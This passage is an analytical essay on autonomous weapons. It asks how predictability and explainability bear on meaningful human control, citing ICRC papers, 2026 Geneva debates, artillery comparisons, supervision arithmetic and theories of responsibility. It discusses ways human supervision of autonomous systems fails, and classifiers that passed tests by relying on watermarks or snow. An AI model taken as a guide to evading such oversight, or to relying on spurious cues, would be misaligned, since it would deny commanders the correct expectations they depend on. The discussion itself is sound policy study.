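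This example also depends on the road staying the same. UNIDIR cautions that autonomous systems will not always perform in real use as they did in testing. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell which changes matter. Mohan mentions an image classifier that recognised horses by the watermarks and copyright tags on its training pictures. It would have kept doing well on pictures from the same source, and that record would have seemed a reason to trust it, but anyone who knew it relied on the tags would have expected it to fail to recognise horses in a field.

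The swarm is harder to classify because its behaviour can be explainable but hard to predict. Suppose that each of fifty drones keeps thirty metres from its nearest neighbour, drifts towards the middle of the group and turns towards any radio signal it detects. An engineer can explain every turn a drone makes. But which drone detects a signal first depends on gusts of wind and small differences in position, and the others follow it, so nobody can confidently predict whether the swarm will stay together or split, with one half over a village. A simulation would help only as far as someone could measure the starting conditions.

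It is debatable whether the swarm's behaviour is explainable. Kwik and Van Engers observe that a system can be opaque overall even when people can interpret each model within it, so they might well move the swarm one column to the right. A replay of ten thousand small turns would correctly explain why the swarm split, but it would hardly be useful. A landmine belongs in this cell more clearly, if predictability means operational predictability, because every explosion has the same short explanation but nobody can foresee who will set it off.

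An example for the last cell is a munition that revises its own target profile after each mission. Its test results apply to a version that no longer exists. If it hits a weather radar, investigators can replay the signal to an exact copy only if someone has saved the version that flew. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own programming. That seems too sweeping, because a gun that corrects its aim for barrel wear within fixed limits also adjusts itself in the field, and its behaviour can be both explained and predicted. Wood cites legal scholars who think that learning in the field calls for a much stricter weapons review but does not by itself make a weapon unpredictable. How far a machine belongs in this cell depends on how much it is allowed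 to change and on whether anyone keeps the old versions.

### Soldiers and dogs

Armies have always relied on fighters whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Wood compares opaque AI to a combat assault dog. Nobody can see how the dog's mind works, but the handler who trained with it can generally predict what it will do. An animal psychologist may know far more than the handler about what drives dogs and still predict this dog less well. Wood's pet dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, including one for food he suspects is there and a more frantic one for food he has located. Wood can tell them apart at once but doubts that a written description would help a stranger, who would not know what "more frantic" was being compared with.

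This example suggests that familiarity gives people explanations that are hard to pass on to others, rather than, as Wood concludes, something that explanations cannot give. Recognising that Buddy is sniffing because he has located food explains the sniffing, and correctly, as far as one can tell. The explanation is not mechanistic, since it leaves out nerves and scent receptors, but few people would ask for those. If being explainable means that a given person can get a correct and useful account, Buddy is fairly explainable to his owner and barely explainable to anyone else.

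Phillips and colleagues reviewed research in psychology and found people's accounts of their own decisions "largely unreliable". In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. People also misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone, and skills become harder to put into words as they become automatic. A soldier who sincerely says they fired because a man was reaching for a rifle may therefore be wrong about what led them to shoot.

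Explainability is a meaningful demand even though people fail to meet it. When a soldier reports firing because someone appeared to move towards a rifle, the statement doesn't have to describe the soldier's brain. It is correct if the soldier would have held fire without that apparent movement. Others can check it against the camera footage and the soldier's conduct on other days. A machine could meet the same standard without anyone tracing its calculations. If an explanation had to give the complete mechanism, no soldier's behaviour would be explainable. But a reason must do more than sound sensible, because people have invented sensible reasons for choices they never made.

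The comparison is less useful for predicting behaviour. A handler gets to know one dog over years, whereas a software update can change how every drone in a fleet behaves overnight. People also have a rough sense of what confuses a dog or a tired sentry. If Stadelmann and colleagues are right that machine errors look nonsensical to people, that sense is a poor guide to when a classifier will fail.

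### What one property reveals about the other

People can use a faithful account of a whole system to predict its response to a given input, if the account is short enough for them to apply. The account does not cover which inputs the system will meet, so it improves technical predictability much more than operational predictability. More detail can even make predictions worse. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted a model's outputs better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing more overloaded them.

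Predictions can also test explanations. If an engineer says that the munition matches only on frequency and pulse interval, it should ignore a transmitter with a different pulse interval. If it attacks one, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A successful prediction is less conclusive, because rival explanations may predict the same behaviour in every case tried so far. For example, whether a classifier recognises horses or watermarks, we would expect it to label a watermarked picture of a horse as "horse".

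A machine's good record reveals almost nothing about why it behaves as it does, which can leave forecasts of its behaviour incomplete. An error rate of one in fifty does not show whether the errors are independent or linked, as they would be if the munition mistook one common model of civilian radar for its target. Linked errors make it far more likely that a single search will result in several wrong attacks. Testers could discover such a link by trying many radars of the same model, but they might not think to do so without an explanation of the errors.

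## Why less predictable machines are said to need more human control

Suppose that two armies each own a loitering munition that hunts radars. One army has flown its munition for years and knows that it sometimes dives on a particular make of weather radar. The other has just bought a munition that makes about as many mistakes, but nobody can say in advance what it will mistake for a target. Most people would want someone to watch the new munition more closely. The argument behind this intuition has three premises and a conclusion:

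1. People who use force must be able to anticipate its effects and limit them.
2. If they can foresee what a weapon will do, they can limit its effects before use, by choosing where, when and against what to use it.
3. If they cannot foresee this, they must limit its effects during use, by watching the weapon and stopping it when necessary.
4. Therefore, the less predictable a weapon is, the more control people need during use.

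*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper by Roff and Richard Moyes, contains an early version of this idea. They treat technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into an outcome in a particular setting, and say that predictable, reliable and transparent technology strengthens human control because it helps users understand the tool. But they list the capacity for timely intervention as a separate element of control, needed in addition to predictability. The argument above adds the assumption that one can make up for a lack of the other.

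The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) similarly describes predictability as a way to connect human intent with the outcome of an attack. It says this connection is effectively broken if a weapon keeps learning after it has been tested.

### What the law requires people to foresee

The ICRC defended something close to the first premise when the Group of Governmental Experts met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They must therefore be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" those effects.

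The ICRC bases this view on existing law, which prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. It also prohibits using an otherwise lawful weapon without directing it at such an objective or limiting its effects as required. The ICRC's position paper says that using a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain is like "blind firing". For example, the ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what could trigger it besides enemy military vehicles. Presumably the attack would be indiscriminate even if the weapon happened to hit only enemy vehicles. The proportionality rule also depends on foresight, because an attacker who has no idea what harm to expect cannot judge whether it would be excessive.

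Singapore warned the same meeting against asking for too much predictability. It said that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", and that what counts is the effects of a weapon's normal, intended or expected use. Ukraine pointed to the standard of the reasonable military commander, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed for judging such decisions.

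The difference between Singapore and the ICRC is smaller than it may seem, because the ICRC's position paper asks users to allow only for reasonably foreseeable changes. Singapore is right that attackers need not foresee everything. No weapon could meet that standard, since, as the ICRC accepts in its ethics report, nothing is completely predictable, including weapons under direct human control. But a prospective standard still requires commanders to estimate the effects of an attack. It protects a commander who had good grounds for an estimate that proved wrong, for instance because a civilian radar arrived that morning, but it is hard to see how it could protect one who knew there were no grounds for any estimate. The premise therefore holds in the modest form that people who use force must be able to reasonably predict its effects and keep them within lawful limits.

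The law does not specify how precise the expectation must be. In its position paper, the ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm, whose behaviour people can predict only as a set of probabilities. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Relying on probabilities cannot be enough to show that a weapon is indiscriminate, because gunners rely on them too.

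### The comparison with artillery

Shells fired from the same gun at the same settings land in a scattered pattern, because the wind, the propellant and the barrel vary slightly. Once a shell is in the air, its crew cannot call it back. If the law required exact foresight, or control until impact, it would prohibit ordinary artillery, and states have never interpreted the law that way.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses two archers to explain why. The expert senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull. The novice wants to hit the target just as much but shoots rashly. Neither can influence the arrow in flight, but Devitt says only the expert has meaningful control, because only the expert has the competence to guide it to the target. Devitt adds that for most of history, people have judged those who fire weapons from a distance in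 the same way. They accepted civilian deaths from unforeseen causes as "terrible but not immoral" if those who fired had done the best they could with what they knew.

Artillery therefore shows that control before use can be enough. But it has features that many autonomous weapons lack. Gunners know from many test firings how widely their shells scatter around the point a person chose. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the munition over the valley circles for two hours. An enemy can also lure the munition with a false signal, which would not work on an unguided shell. The ICRC's ethics report similarly contrasts autonomous weapons with cruise missiles, which may fly for a long time but head for a specific target at a specific time.

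The need for human control therefore depends on how far the possible outcomes spread from what the user intended, and how well the user knows that spread. If testers had measured a swarm's behaviour as thoroughly as a gun's, under the conditions of the planned attack, the ICRC's objection to probabilities would be much weaker. Few swarms are likely to be tested that thoroughly, so the ICRC may still be right in practice.

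Artillery also complicates the idea that people must keep control during use. Ireland had proposed that people should retain the capacity to act on their judgements throughout a weapon's operation. Finland replied that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway took the proposal to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point, not that they must have constant control. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. It argued that if the law required only care, a diligent commander would satisfy it "whatever the system was capable of doing".

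The duty to call off an unlawful attack gives Pakistan's view some support. But the duty extends only to what is feasible, and an attacker might say that recalling a munition with no radio link is not feasible. In its position paper, the ICRC rejects this excuse where the attacker could have used another weapon that allowed someone to intervene. It says the rules may then require the attacker to choose that weapon. By the same reasoning, a commander who has both ordinary artillery shells and a missile that an operator can steer away may have to use the missile. Where there is no such alternative, however, the duty does not seem to forbid weapons that nobody can recall.

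### Whether supervision can replace foresight

Some states already accept that control before use can reduce the need for control during use. Israel told the Geneva meeting that people can exercise judgement through system design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without supervising it continuously. Canada said human judgement determines how much control a situation requires and whether that control is direct or indirect. Norway agreed that a decision before activation can be enough, but said this is not always the case, because attackers have a duty of constant care and may need to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

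A simple model with invented numbers helps test whether supervision can also make up for poor foresight. Let p be the share of a weapon's attacks that would be wrong if nobody intervened, and v the share of those wrong attacks that a supervisor stops. The share of attacks that are wrong and not stopped is p(1 − v). If a commander will accept a share of at most r, v must be at least 1 − r/p. The table uses an r of 0.5%, or five unstopped wrong attacks in every 1,000 the weapon begins.

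| Attacks that would be wrong (p) | Wrong attacks per 1,000 | Number the supervisor must stop | Share the supervisor must stop (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2% | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 10% | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 20% | 200 | 195 | 97.5% |

The acceptable share, r, should be lower for weapons that can do more harm. The ICRC's ethics report notes that few people would argue for autonomous nuclear weapons, even if they were extremely predictable.

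The table shows that weapons that make more errors need better supervision. A weapon can make many errors and still be predictable, but predictability can reduce the need for supervision because a commander can avoid errors that follow a known pattern. Suppose a weapon would make 1,000 attacks, 20 of them wrong, and 16 of those 20 would be among the 100 attacks made at dusk. A commander who knows this can forbid attacks at dusk. That leaves 4 wrong attacks in 900, or about 0.44%, which is within the limit without any supervisor. If nobody has noticed a pattern in the 20 errors, the commander cannot do this, and a supervisor must stop 15 of them. Likewise, the two armies' radar-hunting munitions make equally many mistakes, but only one army knows which radars to keep its munition away from.

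Poor predictability can also mean that nobody knows p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, an average of 5.5%. If p were known to be 5.5%, a supervisor who stopped 91% of wrong attacks would meet the limit. But if p turns out to be 10%, that supervisor lets through 0.9%, nearly twice the limit. To stay within the limit in both cases, the supervisor must stop 95%. Uncertainty about the error rate therefore means that supervision must catch a larger share of wrong attacks, even when the expected number of errors stays the same.

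### When more supervision does not help

So far, the model assumes that a commander can raise v at will, perhaps by assigning another operator. In practice, the conditions that make a weapon unpredictable often make it harder to supervise. An operator who knows that the munition confuses weather radars with its target can look for that error, but has to check everything if the errors follow no known pattern.

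The ICRC's ethics report describes a related problem it calls "surprises", in which people may not fully understand what a machine is doing when they need to take over. In its example, an airliner's autopilot failed and the pilot took back control without understanding the situation well enough to respond correctly. In war, an enemy trick that deceives the software may also deceive a supervisor who sees only the software's output.

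Suppose that as p rises from 2% to 10%, the share of wrong attacks that the supervisor stops falls from 80% to 60%. Wrong attacks that the supervisor fails to stop then rise from 0.4% to 4% of all attacks, a tenfold increase caused by a fivefold increase in the weapon's errors and the supervisor's lower success rate.

Speed has the same effect. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. If 30% of a weapon's wrong attacks happen too fast for anyone to stop, even a perfect supervisor can stop only 70% of them, and the weapon stays within the 0.5% limit only if p is no more than about 1.7%. If all its attacks are too fast, a supervisor cannot stop any of the wrong ones, and p must be no more than 0.5%.

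Singapore's example is therefore a good reason to exempt some weapons from close supervision, but only if they rarely go wrong on their own. Some air-defence guns may qualify, since an incoming missile has a distinctive speed and path. The example does not justify a weapon that is both fast and unpredictable. The speaker who discussed the C-RAM gun seemed to assume that short periods of operation can make up for a lack of time to intervene. Singapore's example also shows that they can, if the gun is off when it would be likely to fire at the wrong thing. If friendly aircraft are as common when the gun is on as when it is off, shorter periods of operation reduce the number of mistakes but not the chance that a given shot is a mistake.

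Software could take over part of the supervisor's work. Finland noted that an autonomous weapon's own software may be able to abort an attack after people can no longer do so, and Devitt imagines a projectile that turns away when a child walks into the target building. If an automatic check stopped 80% of wrong attacks and a supervisor stopped 75% of the rest, together they would stop 95%. But the supervisor might stop fewer than 75%, because the errors that the check missed may be the hardest to spot. The check could also fail in ways that nobody foresees. The ICRC's position paper says that such technical features do not by themselves fulfil an attacker's duty to take precautions.

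Less predictable weapons therefore need more control during use only within a range of error rates. Below that range, a weapon errs rarely enough to meet the limit without supervision. Above it, no realistic supervisor could stop enough of the errors, and the remaining choices are to restrict the weapon more tightly or not to use it. Restrictions on the area, duration and types of target can keep a weapon away from situations where it is likely to err. Norway also wanted to limit the number of attacks a weapon may make before someone authorises it again. If 4% of attacks are still wrong after supervision, 25 attacks will include one wrong attack on average, while two attacks will include 0.08. Such a cap reduces the total harm but does not make any single attack more likely to be right, and the ICRC holds that every strike must be lawful.

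States have regulated some unsupervised weapons through design requirements, without requiring people to watch them more closely. According to the ICRC's position paper, a 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, exempts some weapons with fewer than ten, provided each bomb is designed to detect and attack a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself. The states that joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines decided that restrictions were not enough.

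The ICRC now proposes something similar for autonomous weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that ICRC representative Gisel called for a ban on weapons whose operators "cannot adequately predict, anticipate the effects of the use of force". On this view, a very unpredictable weapon should be banned rather than supervised more closely.

### Unpredictable soldiers and predictable wrongs

Soldiers are unpredictable too, and commanders do not watch each of them continuously. One reason to let a patrol act out of its commander's sight but forbid a drone to do so is that soldiers have legal duties of their own. A soldier who meets something unexpected can judge the situation, hold fire and answer for the decision later. When a drone meets something unexpected, the last human judgement may have been the decision to launch it, so whoever launched it needed to foresee more.

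Soldiers' unpredictability can also be valuable. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, in which an Afghan girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The team did not target her, although a lethal weapon might have done so legally. Someone who knew only what the law allowed might not have predicted their restraint, but few people would want soldiers to be more predictable in that respect.

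Still, the comparison with soldiers is useful for deciding how many wrong attacks are acceptable. It would be unreasonable to demand that a machine make none if trained people could not achieve this either. Suppose human crews wrongly attacked 3% of the time in a certain kind of mission and a machine only 2%. There would then be a serious case for using the machine, even if its errors were harder to foresee. Supporters of autonomous weapons often claim such an advantage, but the ICRC's ethics report calls these claims contentious in the absence of supporting evidence.

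A machine can also be predictably unlawful. Weapons that select people as targets may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it, because the two movements can look alike to a sensor. A commander who knows this can confidently predict that the weapon will kill people who are trying to surrender, which is a reason not to launch it. The ICRC's position paper says that using such weapons on a large scale could violate the prohibition on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. Predictability alone therefore does not show that a weapon needs no supervision. This is consistent with the argument for human control, which requires people to limit the effects of force as well as anticipate them.

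In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024), who previously published as Devitt, doubts that predictability deserves so much attention. Conroy told a Red Cross conference that "focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". Conroy said that, arguably, people in the loop meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians that AI has enabled in current wars, and the AI did what they asked. Conroy also thinks people's views of what is predictable enough are likely to be subjective and to vary with military objectives.

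Conroy names no particular case, but the reasoning is sound for people who intend to harm civilians. Supervisors stop only the attacks they want to stop, so for such people v is zero, and neither a predictable weapon nor close supervision protects civilians from them. But many commanders try to obey the law, and they need to know what their weapons will do. Conroy accepts this, saying that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to be responsible for using it. The objection is therefore mainly about priorities. Conroy would put more effort into legal training, reviews of new weapons and better information about civilians in the area, none of which conflicts with making weapons more predictable.

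### The dignity objection

Some critics think no degree of predictability can justify letting a machine kill people. They believe the way people die matters, as well as the number of deaths. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects, or "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". On this view, letting a machine decide to kill an enemy soldier wrongs that soldier, even if a person could lawfully kill him.

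The ICRC's ethics report explains the objection by distinguishing a cause from a reason. If a weapon kills a soldier, investigators may be able to show that the soldier matched the target profile. The match explains what caused the attack, but it does not justify killing this soldier in these circumstances. A person looking at the same soldier could have decided not to shoot, even if shooting was lawful.

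Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that results matter more, and that a more precise weapon would spare civilians. Even if it did, that would not fully answer the objection, which concerns how the weapon's targets die. The comparison with artillery is harder for critics to answer. A soldier who dies in a bombardment usually dies without anyone having considered them individually, and it is not obvious that this shows more respect for human dignity than an autonomous weapon does. Critics can answer that a person at least decided to strike that place at that moment for a reason. This is convincing when the alternative is a weapon that searches a whole district for hours, but less so when an operator sends a drone into a trench moments after seeing enemy soldiers there, even if the drone makes the final choice among them. Those who think that a person must decide on each killing will reject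 both weapons, but they then have to explain why they accept artillery fire.

The objection to machines choosing whom to kill, if it succeeds, applies even to a machine that never makes a wrong attack, so neither better predictions nor a supervisor who only corrects errors would weaken it. It applies mainly to weapons that target people. The strictest version does not cover a munition that hunts radars, although the munition may kill the radar's crew. The ICRC treats unpredictability and the targeting of people as separate problems. According to Al-Monitor, Gisel called for one ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and another on those that target people, but not for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

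*The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) takes up Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI and argues that no autonomous system should select and attack a person without meaningful human control. On 3 December 2026, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* renewed the call for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

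### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Someone who opposes autonomous killing because machines are unpredictable should drop that opposition once machines become predictable enough, but someone who opposes it because it offends human dignity should not. A dispute in the United States in 2026 might have tested this distinction. Anthropic let the Department of War use its AI model Claude but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.

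*Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use* (Mills, 2026) reports that a district judge blocked the blacklisting because it violated Anthropic's rights under the First and Fifth Amendments. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company. The court found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Neither ruling, as reported, depended on whether Claude was reliable enough to control weapons. The Pentagon complained of operational uncertainty, but it blamed this on the limits Anthropic had set, not on unpredictable behaviour by Claude.

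## Why explanations are said to matter for human control

A commander who can predict what a weapon will do can often limit its effects before launch. It is less obvious that the commander also needs to know why the weapon behaves as it does. Wood thinks this is unnecessary for simple autonomous weapons. A soldier who knows when a weapon works and when it fails, and acts on that knowledge, can use it ethically and lawfully without being able to repair or redesign it.

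People who want more than this give four arguments, which they often merge:

- Nobody can give informed approval to a target without knowing the reasons for choosing it.
- It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not have understood.
- Engineers cannot correct a fault without knowing its cause.
- A lawful attack must be open to investigation.

These arguments concern different people at different times, so an explanation that satisfies one may do nothing for another.

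### Approving a target

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, bases the argument about informed approval on an attacker's three main legal duties. The first, distinction, can depend on whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. A US Navy handbook says international law does not define this, and calls for an "honest determination" based on all the available facts. Sullivan thinks a commander can hardly make that determination without knowing the facts behind the software's output. A commander judging proportionality must weigh civilian harm against a military advantage that changes with the wider campaign, but cannot tell how an opaque program has weighed them. Precautions include verifying the target, which is difficult without knowing what evidence pointed to it.

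But the reasons for attacking a target differ from the causes of the software's output. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone checks the video, sees no weapon, and catches the mistake without needing to find out why the program made it. People can therefore give or refuse informed approval without an explanation if they have evidence of their own.

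The argument is stronger when the software's output is the only evidence. Suppose a program recommends 100 targets, of which 5 are wrong. An operator who sees only the recommendations may know the error rate, but cannot tell which 5 to reject. Now suppose the display also gives the main reason for each recommendation, and "parked beside a known depot" is the reason for 4 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. An operator who rejects all 14 leaves 86 targets, of which 1 is wrong, or about 1.2%. Only experiments can show whether real operators use explanations this well.

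Even here, engineers may need the explanation more than the operator does. If trials had already shown that parking beside a depot is a poor reason to select a target, engineers could have set the program to ignore it. An explanation at the moment of approval helps when the operator knows something the engineers could not have known, such as that a market opened beside the depot this morning. The operator also needs time to consider the explanation, which may be scarce when a system identifies many targets. According to Sullivan, Israeli officials credited Habsora, an AI system that identifies targets, with raising the number of available targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day.

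If nobody will supervise the weapon, people have to give their approval in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares this with an advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. Commanders would study the weapon in exercises and in simulations, which could slow its actions enough for people to follow. They would then draw up an "advance control directive" to govern its use. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, likewise accepts control before use as a substitute for continuous oversight.

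*Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) proposes that users of a weapon should be able to say which external conditions will make it apply force, though they need not understand its code. Similarly, patients can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, but they need to know the risks. If a weapon uses a network trained to recognise tanks, it would not be enough to say that it attacks "things that look like tanks", because this describes what the designers wanted, not what the network responds to.

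The argument that commanders need explanations to give informed approval is most convincing when it concerns knowledge they can act on, such as which civilian radars a munition might attack. But this requires an explanation of the whole system before launch, not of each decision during the attack.

### Wood's doubts about explanations for operators

Wood accepts that explanations help engineers to design weapons and find faults, but thinks they are much less useful to the people who deploy them and may even do harm. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image program highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky". The highlighted evidence for "transverse flute" looked almost the same. Operators who have seen a system perform well may treat such displays as justifications and overlook their flaws.

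Wood also fears that explanations will make armed forces careless about training. Commanders might assume that anyone with general experience of AI can supervise any system that explains itself. They might treat explainability as a formality, then deploy a weapon without anyone who can reliably predict what it will do. Wood would prefer to give each system, or each small group of linked systems, a dedicated handler who has trained with it.

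Wood uses the case of the USS Vincennes to argue that such teams matter more than explanations. The crew of this American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames failures in how people worked with the ship's combat system and with other units. Everything about that system could in principle be explained, and Wood thinks better communication would have prevented the attack.

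The best reply to Wood is that familiarity mainly helps with the kinds of mistake a handler has already seen. Wood and Rebera concede that people may be unable to set suitable limits for an opaque weapon "because users may not even know what mistakes could occur, or why". They suggest relying on good character, practical judgement and a minimum of knowledge about the system. But judgement depends on information. A wise commander who doesn't know that the munition confuses weather radars with its target has no particular reason to ask where the weather radars are.

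A handler also can't gain experience with a munition that explodes on its first mission, and has to learn from tests of similar ones. Wood's warning about misleading explanations is still fair. It supports insisting on faithful explanations and continuing to train handlers, but it doesn't justify launching a weapon without knowing what triggers it.

### Responsibility for what nobody understood

The argument about fairness concerns what philosophers call a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Such a gap could arise because, as Devitt explains, people are usually to blame only for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen.

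Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses an example from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a manager, rejects a job applicant, April, because accredited software recommended rejecting her. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to think it is unbiased, and it gives no reasons for its recommendations. Kozlovski distinguishes three senses in which Herbert might be responsible for the discrimination. Herbert isn't accountable, meaning deserving of blame, because he could not have known he was discriminating. He isn't answerable, because he cannot explain why the software marked April down. And no one can attribute the discrimination to his values. An officer who approves a target on the advice of a certified but faulty program might be in the same position.

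Wood (2024), replying to Isaac Taylor's work on collective responsibility, doubts that responsibility gaps are common with autonomous weapons, because in almost all cases someone is plainly responsible for deciding to deploy them and for what follows. This argument is persuasive when people know how little they understand the weapon. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can say what it will attack is responsible for taking that risk, just as someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result.

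Wood's answer is less convincing when a careful commander had good reason to be confident but was wrong. Blame may then pass to someone else, as when investigators turn to the manufacturer after a bomb malfunctions. But if the manufacturer could not have foreseen the fault either, there may be nobody to blame. A military bureaucracy could still name someone who will "carry the can", but Moyes considers it unacceptable to hold people accountable on paper if they lacked the understanding to be morally responsible.

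Kwik and Van Engers warn that a weapon's opacity could protect its designers and users from criminal punishment by keeping them ignorant. According to them, the International Criminal Court requires that defendants knew the violation "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Some courts require only that defendants knew of a risk and accepted it, but people who know nothing about how a weapon works might not meet that standard either.

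*US v. Coscia*, in which a trader's software placed false orders to manipulate the market, illustrates the problem. The court relied heavily on testimony that the trader had asked for software that did this. If he had only asked it to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, prosecutors might not have been able to prove intent. Similarly, commanders who read before launch that a munition may attack weather radars cannot later claim they didn't know. An explanation they receive only after the attack does not change what they knew when they ordered it.

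### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical account of how people can remain responsible for what autonomous systems do. Campaigners and governments had been calling for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. The paper draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can prevent someone from responding to a good reason, and brainwashing can make a person act on reasons that are not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

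The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, the system should correctly detect whether there are children at a target, and hold fire if their presence is a reason not to attack. The "system" includes people, procedures and surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists might therefore satisfy the condition on a road that cyclists cannot use, and a munition that cannot recognise a farmhouse might satisfy it over an empty desert.

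The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap here, even if everyone is acting in good faith, because nobody satisfies both parts of the condition. They say tracing is also meant to prevent harm, by ensuring that someone is able and motivated to act before anything goes wrong.

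Explainability mainly serves the tracing condition, since it can give someone the understanding that tracing requires. Kozlovski calls it a common and straightforward way of trying to satisfy that condition, but also quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that explainability is "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for closing responsibility gaps. The programmers could explain the weapon perfectly and still not feel responsible for its use, so explainability is not sufficient. It may also be unnecessary if a commander can learn enough from trials about what the weapon can do. Kozlovski notes that the theory deliberately leaves open whether a person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only knowledge of its usual behaviour.

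People may need an explanation to check that a system satisfies the tracking condition, even though the system can satisfy it without explaining anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Like the classifier that recognised horses by the watermarks on their pictures, it gave correct answers without tracking the right property. An explanation of what it relied on would have revealed this.

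Neither condition guarantees good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander could have meaningful control of a weapon that cannot comply with the law and deliberately use it in an unlawful attack. The commander would then clearly be to blame.

### Correcting faults and judging whether a weapon can discriminate

Wood and the supporters of explainability agree that engineers benefit from knowing why a machine failed, but they do not always need to know this to fix it. If a munition mistakes weather radars for its target, an army could keep the munition away from them, or retrain its software on more recordings of them, without finding out why it made the mistake. The claim that Kwik and Van Engers quote, "you cannot fix what you cannot understand", is therefore too strong.

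If a munition wrongly attacks weather radars, engineers who don't know the cause can't tell what else the fault affects. If the munition doesn't account for how fast an antenna rotates, it may also attack airport radars. If the fault comes from interference in the training recordings, quite different objects may be at risk. A repair that works for weather radars could leave these other objects in danger, and the next test might not include them.

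In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating under the law against indiscriminate attacks if nobody can explain its outcome. He also asks whether good test results are enough. A system might have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could later produce disastrous ones. Linking several AI systems could make the problem worse, because people might be unable to explain the combined output.

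Boothby mostly raises questions, but leans towards treating trustworthiness as a matter of degree. States would set the required level according to the task and the likely consequences of an error. A decision to use nuclear weapons might require a trustworthiness score of ten out of ten. Boothby also says that a strict requirement for explanations could make some new weapons unlawful, and expects countries fighting for survival to develop them anyway. Such a rule could still be right even if some countries disobeyed it.

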